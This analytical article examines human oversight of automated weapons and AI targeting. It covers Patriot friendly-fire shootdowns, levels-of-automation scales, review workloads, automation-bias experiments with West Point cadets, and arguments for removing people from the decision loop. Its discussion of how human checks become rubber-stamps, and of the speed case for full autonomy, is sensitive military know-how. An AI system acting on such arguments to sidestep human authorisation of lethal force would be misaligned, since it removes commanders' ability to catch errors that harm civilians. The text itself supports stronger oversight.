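People make their decisions about such weapons in advance. They can limit the directions in which the weapon may fire, define the speed and path that make an object count as a threat, and exempt aircraft that send a friendly identification signal. They also decide when to switch on the automatic mode. These limits can work well over open sea, where few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 m/s, but they are much harder to set over land, among thousands of friendly aircraft.

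The American Patriot system shows the risk of using this approach in crowded skies. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the person on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought that logic reasonable for a nuclear war but "brittle" at lower altitudes, where the software would have to handle ambiguous objects.

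When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. It later upgraded the system against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

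The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

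The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and lack of an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it trained them more on generic threats than on false alarms.

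The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, though the codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF system had failed. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning.

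US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the RAF board's findings, because the crew followed their rules and the board concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

### The US Navy F/A-18

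After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready". The order was meant to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot radars reported a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, there was no missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot interceptor carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight. Hawley believes this one searched for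 the missile, found White's aircraft instead, and killed him.

Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It found that one battery had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. The published summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley's account explains the error, and his team had read the inquiry documents, though he published it 14 years later. Hawley also says an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while Central Command said that no action was warranted. Both could be true if commanders rejected the recommendation.

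On either account, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence. They used the same kind of radar and the same classification software, so they could easily make the same mistake, as with the two sensors and the decoy in the earlier example.

The army board also thought the tactical director had enough information to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The director may not have known, or may have forgotten under pressure, that "ready" meant "fire". If so, the director was not expecting a launch and would have found it hard to stop.

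### What the inquiries said about trust

Patriot fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Friendly aircraft were a large share of its engagements despite this low rate because coalition flights outnumbered engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to one, which is the base-rate problem again.

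The board blamed poor IFF, which exercises had already revealed, and poor links between air defence systems. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with coalition aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. It recorded a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

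Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but this information did not reach operator training. Crews practised rote drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key posts. In its own inquiry, the army called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

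After the F/A-18 incident, the air force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents but, as Hawley notes, some ballistic missiles would arrive before anyone could get permission. He thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack. By 2017 the army had improved its training and checks, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

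Putting people in charge of each shot does not remove the problem either. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that IFF and the data link had been failing for weeks and that the ship's team had labelled the aircraft "unknown". For almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing.

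Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected in a more recent incident. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest an automatic missile battery.

### Judging what an attack did

In battle damage assessment, analysts work out what an attack achieved. They look first for physical damage, such as a hole in a radar's antenna, then ask whether the radar still works and whether the enemy's air defence network can function without it. The answers can differ, since a radar with no visible damage may be useless because its generator has burned, and the enemy may cover the gap with another radar by evening.

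According to *Battle damage assessment*, American guidance also calls for assessing whether the attack met the commander's objectives, whether it caused collateral damage, and whether to attack again. Other effects, such as jamming, are harder to judge than strikes. If an enemy radio goes quiet, the jamming may have worked, or the enemy may have switched it off to avoid detection.

Civilian harm is especially easy to miss from the air. A drone can film a collapsed roof but not the people under it. A report of "no civilian casualties observed" may mean only that nobody could see inside. A reliable count usually requires witness accounts, hospital records and visits to a site that the attacker may be unable to reach.

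The volume of strikes makes assessment harder. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, Breaking Defense reported. That is about 342 a day. If one analyst took an hour to assess each target carefully, each day's strikes would need about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Software can help by comparing images from before and after a strike, marking the changes, and sorting written reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can review damage assessment reports and automatically produce new output from them. This saves time, but a mistake in a report can then pass into the next round of targeting without anyone looking at the original images. Using the same recognition model to find targets and assess strikes is also risky, because a model that mistook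 an inflatable decoy for a launcher may mistake its burnt remains for a destroyed launcher.

Confirmation from a different source is much stronger. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements in 2003 as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success. However, these results cover only the missiles Patriot engaged. Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that Iraq fired at least 23 missiles. Some of the others were heading for places Patriot had no orders to defend, so the results don't show how well it protected everyone in range.

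### How a wrong assessment becomes false data

Suppose rockets hit 30 decoys and analysts record 30 destroyed launchers. The enemy had 50 launchers and still has 50, but the army's database now shows 20. In the earlier search among 10,000 vehicles, one flag from the classifier meant a 19% chance of a launcher. If software takes its starting odds from the database, the same flag now gives about 9%, so the army becomes more likely to dismiss a correct detection. If engineers also add the decoy images to the training data as confirmed launchers, the next version of the classifier will learn to classify decoys as launchers.

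Analysts can also cause harm by recording a destroyed target as intact. For example, the army may attack a wrecked launcher again while rescuers are beside it.

The US Army had bad feedback on Patriot's performance in the 1991 war. It first claimed that Patriot had succeeded in about 80% of its engagements over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, and later lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%. Independent reviews then found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. By then the apparent success had shaped how the army used the system. Hawley links this apparent success to the culture of trusting Patriot without question, and says that the army cut training and the experience level of its crews after the war. The army also did not act on anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft.

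If the chain stops at "effect", no one can detect such errors from its records, because they look the same whether the targets were identified correctly or not. Of 100 strikes on objects that the software labelled "launcher, 92%", about eight hit something else if the score is accurate. If the same decoys fooled both sensors, as in the earlier example, the true probability was 31% and about 69 strikes hit something else. In both cases the log contains 100 detections, 100 approvals and 100 hits.

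Investigators could tell the two cases apart by checking 20 of the strikes. They should expect one or two wrong targets in the first case and about 14 in the second. The 20 must be a random sample, since strikes with clear video or public complaints may not be typical. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Checking strikes also reveals only the objects that the army attacked by mistake. To estimate how many launchers it failed to identify, the army would have to re-examine a sample of the vehicles that its software had dismissed.

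## Where a person can be placed in the chain and how much time that leaves

Two officers who are both "in the loop" can have very different jobs. One studies drone video, concludes that a vehicle is a launcher and orders rockets fired at it. The other presses "approve" for a target that software has found, identified and matched to a weapon. Telling these jobs apart requires knowing which steps the software performs and how much of each it leaves to the officer.

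### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. These stages closely match the military chain if fusion is treated as a separate stage.

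| Stage | Part of the chain | Little automation | Heavy automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sense | A soldier points a camera | Software points the camera after a radar report |
| Analysing information | Fuse | An analyst compares two reports by eye | Software merges them into one track, "launcher, 92%" |
| Selecting a decision | Decide | An officer chooses the target and the weapon | Software chooses both |
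| Acting | Effect | A gunner aims and fires | A missile follows the target by itself |

To describe the degree of automation, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped to develop in the 1970s. It applies most directly to choosing and carrying out an action:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
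6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 up. The term "in the loop" therefore covers everyone from an officer with a paper map to one who only presses a button.

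The phrase also leaves out the other stages. Even with only three settings for each of the four stages (in, on or out of the loop), there are 81 possible arrangements, and 27 of them keep a person in the loop at the deciding stage. Those 27 include one where people also watch the sensors and check the fused picture, and another where nobody sees anything until the request for approval appears.

Patriot shows why the stages other than the decision matter. For the decision to fire, its semi-automatic mode is level 5 and its automatic mode is level 6. Neither mode would have corrected the label that led to the loss of the British Tornado, because the software mislabeled the aircraft in the analysis stage.

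American definitions of a human in the loop vary in which stages they cover. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. That definition concerns the decision to attack, while US nuclear policy is broader. It forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the earlier stages, so software that filtered missile warnings with nobody checking it might break the rule even if the president made every decision.

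Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, promised in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His promise is compatible with any of the 27 arrangements.

Experiments offer some guidance on which stages to leave to people. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Participants responded faster in a monitoring task this way than under full automation, and the researchers concluded that pilots should keep the final release. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes simulation trials with 30 people. Automating the action stage improved performance most while the automation worked, but when it failed,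 people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

Both results favour keeping people involved in the action, though neither measured whether people choose the right targets. Jamieson and Skraaning also warn that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and want researchers to move away from artificial tasks. The 2000 model is more reliable for describing a weapon system than for predicting how safe it will be.

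### A five-level scale from the National Defense University

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) presents a newer scale that sorts systems into five levels. Annett and Giordano are researchers at the US National Defense University, but the views are their own, not official policy.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output |
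| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Decides, relying partly on the software | Early bias and fewer options |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Designs and authorises in advance | Nobody is clearly responsible |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs its own actions | Oversees strategy from a distance | Escalation and loss of command |

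This scale shows two things more clearly than the older one. At level 2, software can already shape a decision by how it frames the options, before the officer starts to think about them. At levels 4 and 5, people still influence what happens, but earlier, by designing the system and setting its limits.

The drawback is that each system gets a single number. If an officer chooses a target without software and fires a guided shell at it, the decision is at level 1 or below, but the shell steers itself, which sounds more like level 3. The 2000 model avoids this problem because it can give the decision a low level and the action a high one.

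Annett and Giordano define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's outputs, "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can stop could qualify if someone had set its limits properly beforehand. That may be acceptable for a missile interceptor, but for a weapon searching a town it leaves out most of what people usually want from human control. They also propose compulsory human checkpoints when an operation passes a defined threshold of escalation, which would restore some of that control.

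In a concept note of May 2024, the UK government described a similar scale, without numbered levels, that runs from purely human to fully autonomous decisions. Where a decision belongs on that scale depends on the situation, the time and data available, the technology, the law, the risk, and how far people trust the machine. The note gives no rule for cases where these factors conflict, such as when time is short but the risk to civilians is high.

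### What a real check needs

A person who sometimes rejects targets may not be checking them. In the earlier search for launchers, 81% of the classifier's alarms were false. If an officer rejected one alarm in ten at random, the log would show about 25 rejections, but 81% of the approved targets would still be wrong. A useful reviewer has to reject false targets more often than real ones, which requires time, independent information, competence, and the freedom to refuse.

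A person needs at least a few seconds just to become aware of a situation. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, which found that drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness and that their understanding improves with up to about seven. Becoming aware probably takes longer in targeting, because a driver can look at the road, whereas an officer may have to open a video, find the vehicle in it and ask another unit what it can see.

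Independent information means evidence that did not come through the software under review. The UK government's concept note gives the example of a driver who checks a navigation instruction by reading the street sign. An officer who sees only the label "launcher, 92%" has nothing to check it against. Seeing the original image helps, but a good decoy may fool the officer as well as the classifier, so a report from a different kind of sensor is better. In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Michael Santoro doubts that an operator under extreme time pressure can reliably correct a system without information that the system lacks.

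An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for independent evidence. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from a British partnership on AI security, warns that AI often generates the explanations users receive, and that these may hide the real reasons for an output. Someone who finds such an explanation sensible has checked the argument but still has no independent evidence about the launcher. Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, similarly warns in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that reviewers may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it independently.

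A competent officer knows what launchers look like and how the software fails. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm used outside its training environment can produce confident wrong answers, and that operators cannot consistently spot these as they happen. An officer who knows the classifier was trained on desert images can at least be more suspicious of it in a snowy forest.

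How free a person is to refuse depends on what happens to people who refuse. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's centre of expertise on command and control, observes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. According to the UK government's note, rigid military hierarchy can also create authority bias, a tendency to defer to senior people. For example, a captain may hesitate to overrule software that a general has praised.

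Feedback also pushes officers towards approval. If an officer refuses to strike a real launcher and it then fires at an airfield, everyone knows about the mistake, but if the officer approves a strike on a decoy, the army may simply record a destroyed launcher. An army that wants officers to refuse honestly would need to investigate approvals as seriously as refusals and protect officers who refuse for good reasons.

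The Tornado shootdown shows that having time to decide achieves little on its own. ARI writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, but the RAF inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. The inquiry's figure is more reliable because the investigators examined the incident itself. It also makes the case more worrying, because a minute is long enough to question a label, but the crew lacked the independent information and training to do so.

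### How much work the checks take

The classifier in the search for launchers raised about 247 alarms among 10,000 vehicles. Reviewing each alarm for three minutes would take about 12 person-hours, or about three hours for four reviewers working in parallel. At 20 seconds per alarm, roughly the time some Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target in Gaza, the review would take 1.4 person-hours, or about 20 minutes for the same four reviewers.

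Suppose the reviewers approve every real launcher and wrongly approve 10% of the other vehicles. They approve 47.5 launchers and 19.9 other vehicles, so about 30% of the approved targets are still wrong. The reviewers have removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the classifier produced so many that the remaining tenth is still a large share of the approved targets. To bring the share of wrong approvals down to 5%, they would have to reject almost 99% of the false alarms. The 10% is an assumption, and experiments give a better idea of how people perform.

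A second check can do more than a longer first one. Suppose reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of the 247 alarms and pass 67 of them to colleagues, who spend three minutes on each. This takes about 4.7 person-hours, well under half the time needed to give every alarm three minutes. If the second group also approves all the launchers and 10% of the other vehicles, only about 4% of the final approvals are wrong. But this works only if the groups make different mistakes. If both watch the same video and are fooled by the same decoys, the share of wrong approvals stays near 30%.

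Some military plans leave much less time. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the US agency for mapping and satellite imagery, said army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about choosing and dismissing targets (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025). He called this a vision, so the figure is a goal that units may not have reached.

If each decision took three minutes, making 1,000 decisions an hour would keep 50 people working without a break. A cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, would have 72 seconds per decision if everyone worked on different targets. A single commander approving or dismissing all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each, barely more than drivers need to notice what is on the road.

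An army can respond by using systems that escalate decisions to people only when it matters, as LASR hopes systems will. But if the software escalates only the cases with low confidence scores, a convincing decoy will score high and go through unchecked. Reviewers would also need to see a random sample of the high-scoring cases and every case that could endanger civilians.

### How much time removing the person saves

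Claims that people slow down the chain usually cite the total time rather than the time human judgement takes. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from detection to effect, and AI cuts this to 20 by shortening the searching, the retyping and the waiting for messages. If human judgement takes five of those 20 minutes, removing the person saves only five more minutes.

| Illustrative chain | All other work | Human judgement | Total | Judgement's share |
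|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 55 min | 5 min | 60 min | 8% |
| With AI | 15 min | 5 min | 20 min | 25% |
| With much faster AI | 1 min | 5 min | 6 min | 83% |

Real reports fit the first two rows better than the third. Whitworth said one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor as recalling that Project Maven's users once spent 97% of their time gathering data. If so, eliminating their analysis would have saved only 3% of their time, while instant access to the data could have let them work about 33 times faster.

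The third row shows why the argument for removing people may become stronger. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, speeding up one part of a process cannot bring the total time below the time the other parts take. With much faster AI, removing the person would make the whole chain six times faster.

The value of saving five minutes depends on how long the target stays and how many mistakes the person catches. Suppose each vehicle stays in place for a random time between 0 and 60 minutes, and the army hits it if the weapon arrives before the vehicle leaves. A 20-minute chain reaches two-thirds of the vehicles in time, and a 15-minute chain reaches three-quarters. The table compares the results for every 100 alarms, assuming there are enough reviewers to spend five minutes on each alarm. As before, the reviewers approve all the launchers and 10% of the other vehicles.

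| Place | Person checks: launchers hit | Person checks: other vehicles hit | No person: launchers hit | No person: other vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open search, 1 vehicle in 200 a launcher | 12.8 | 5.4 | 14.5 | 60.5 |
| Missile depot, half the vehicles launchers | 65.3 | 0.1 | 73.5 | 1.5 |

In the open search, removing the person gains fewer than two launchers and adds 55 strikes on other vehicles, some of which may be buses. Even a commander who ignored the law would waste 55 weapons. At the depot, removing the person gains about eight launchers and adds between one and two wrong strikes. The case for speed is much stronger there, but the law still requires someone to consider who is in the other vehicles. The classifier and the time saved are the same in both rows, so an army cannot decide whether to remove the person by looking at speed alone.

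A missile 30 seconds away leaves no time for five minutes of human judgement. Suppose the defenders need five seconds to detect and track the missile and ten for an interceptor to reach it. The remaining 15 seconds may be enough for a trained operator to veto an automatic shot (level 6) but not to investigate the target. Some systems leave even less time. ARI notes that Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. As with Phalanx, people then have to make their judgements in advance.

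For a bridge on a planned target list, by contrast, five minutes hardly matter because staff may have worked on the strike for days. An argument for removing people from missile defence therefore does not support removing them from planned targeting.

### The case that human review loses wars, and the replies

A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that human review can be a structural disadvantage. AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An enemy that left the person out could act many times faster. The article applies this argument only to contests in which speed is decisive, and it accepts that people add value in most other defence work.

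Its strongest evidence comes from cyber operations. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects less than a minute by 2028. At that speed, a defender who waits for a person to review each repair could lose the network before the review ends.

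This case does not transfer easily to lethal strikes, which The Cipher Brief itself treats as harder. Defenders can often undo a bad repair to their own software, so they can let a machine act first and have people check afterwards, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus. This suggests automating the decision earlier for reversible effects, such as blocking a network connection, than for a rocket attack.

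Reviewing an AI's results can take far less work than producing them. Examining all 10,000 vehicles in the search for three minutes each would take 500 person-hours, while reviewing the 247 alarms takes 12. The Cipher Brief also argues that any reviewer who doesn't redo the AI's work adds little, and that using the AI has little point if the reviewer does. Here the reviewers add something without repeating the search, though they cannot find the two or three launchers that the classifier missed.

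AI can also give people more time to think. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how "in a perfect world" AI would handle technical detail and leave people more time for strategic choices and compliance with the law. In the illustrative 20-minute chain, staff could triple the time for judgement to 15 minutes and still finish in half the original hour. They could instead attack three times as many targets in the original hour. The choice is up to commanders, and the ambition for 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that some would prefer more targets.

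Speed can also help the enemy. ARI expects adversaries to exploit reliance on autonomy through poisoned training data, electronic warfare and misleading inputs. An army with a fully automatic chain would attack a field of cheap decoys as quickly as a field of launchers, and might run out of missiles before anyone noticed. Keeping a person on the loop may not prevent this, because ARI also argues that shorter decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

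Santoro draws a more radical conclusion in the Modern War Institute article. He considers last-minute human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. His example is a white van that may be carrying explosives. Any rule for attacking such vans balances missed threats against harm to innocent people, and he thinks an army should set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and design, instead of leaving it to a tired soldier. If soldiers can recognise suspicious behaviour from consistent cues, designers can in principle include the same cues in a model. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of engagements.

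This is convincing for missile defence, where nobody has time for anything else. Armies should always decide in advance how much error they will tolerate, but the argument is less convincing for the van. A soldier who learns this morning that a local bakery has bought white vans can use that fact immediately, while developers would have to add it to the model. An officer with a few minutes to spare can also ask for another look or let the van pass. Watching for patterns is a useful addition, but operators can see that a system is attacking the wrong vans only after it has attacked several.

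As a compromise, ARI proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the delay when necessary, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions. ARI admits that the delay could give an advantage to enemies who have none. In a 20-minute chain, it would add only 0.4% to the total time, but it would also bring little benefit, because five seconds is too short to obtain any new information. The rule would matter most in a chain that otherwise took a second or two. Even there, it would need to account for each person's workload, since an officer who receives ten recommendations at once has only half a second for each.

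## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

In the search for launchers, the reviewers were assumed to approve one false alarm in ten. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured something similar in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing how often future US Army officers and civilians of about the same age accept wrong advice from an AI. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

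Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

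### The West Point experiment

In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds to answer.

In most rounds, the cadet gave a first answer, then received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

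For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 respondents from an identical survey run in nine countries in 2022, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They measured the two biases only in the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an AI adviser | 3.9% | 9.0% |
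| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an AI adviser | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the AI was wrong in only about half the rounds. The third row is more useful for targeting because it shows how often people miss the error when the AI is wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only 20 cadet errors.

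The last row probably does not measure aversion. An AI advised the cadets in 516 easier rounds and was right in about 258 of them. The researchers counted 229 rejections of right advice. If all of those were real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 rounds, yet they got 77% right in practice. The count must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore much weaker than it appears.

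### Why the cadets may have done better

The cadets may have made fewer errors because they could do the task. The public got 52% right in practice, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the advice of an AI described as well tested, so that choice is hard to call a bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five questions with two possible answers each are a rough measure of skill, since a person who guessed every time would still get four or five right about 19% of the time.

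The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets attended a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI explain the difference in results, but say they cannot prove it.

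They also report that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, while whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. They interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, which is sensible if the claims armies receive about their software are true, but dangerous if a supplier exaggerates.

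The results also suggest that the 10% assumption was too low. It covered every false alarm the reviewers approved, whereas the cadets' 8% covers only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In other cases, cadets started with the same wrong answer the AI gave. If that happened 23% of the time, the rate at which cadets were wrong in practice, then about 31% of their final answers after wrong advice were wrong.

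At that rate, reviewers would approve about 62 of the 199 false alarms in the launcher search. Even if they also approved every launcher, more than half of the approved targets would be false alarms, compared with 30% under the earlier assumption. Reviewers should do better with three minutes and a video than with ten seconds and a picture of an aircraft, so this result is a reason to question the earlier assumption but does not predict how many false alarms they would approve.

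### The nine-country study

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is based on a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Sweden. The samples in Russia and China included only city dwellers.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one score. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% among people with the lowest scores, 25% among those with middling scores and 16% among those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

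If that is right, a short course on AI could do harm by moving officers from suspicion to overconfidence. But the evidence is thin. The figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate does not always mean more mistakes. Few people had high scores, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In the 2026 comparison, the same kind of score did not predict who followed wrong advice, though its linear model could have missed a curved relationship.

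Other factors had modest effects. People were about four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, and about two points more likely when the adviser was described as well tested.

### Whether the two together beat the better one

An army also needs to know whether a person and software working together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

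The average covers cases with opposite results. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination usually outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Combinations also did worse in tasks that required a decision than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

A reviewer who catches most of the software's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. A reviewer corrects eight of the ten wrong labels but also overrules 10% of the right ones, which is nine. The team ends with 89 correct labels, one fewer than the software alone, because there were nine times as many right labels as wrong ones.

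The same reviewer would be very valuable in the launcher search, where 199 of the 246.5 alarms are false. By overruling 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real launchers, the reviewer would raise the share of correct labels from 19% to 82%. A person therefore helps most where the software is weakest, and an army has to test the software and the reviewers on the same cases to find out where that is.

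Accuracy scores also count all errors equally. The reviewer who reduced the score from 90 to 89 may have stopped eight strikes on civilian vehicles but missed nine launchers. Many commanders would accept that trade, and the law might require it.

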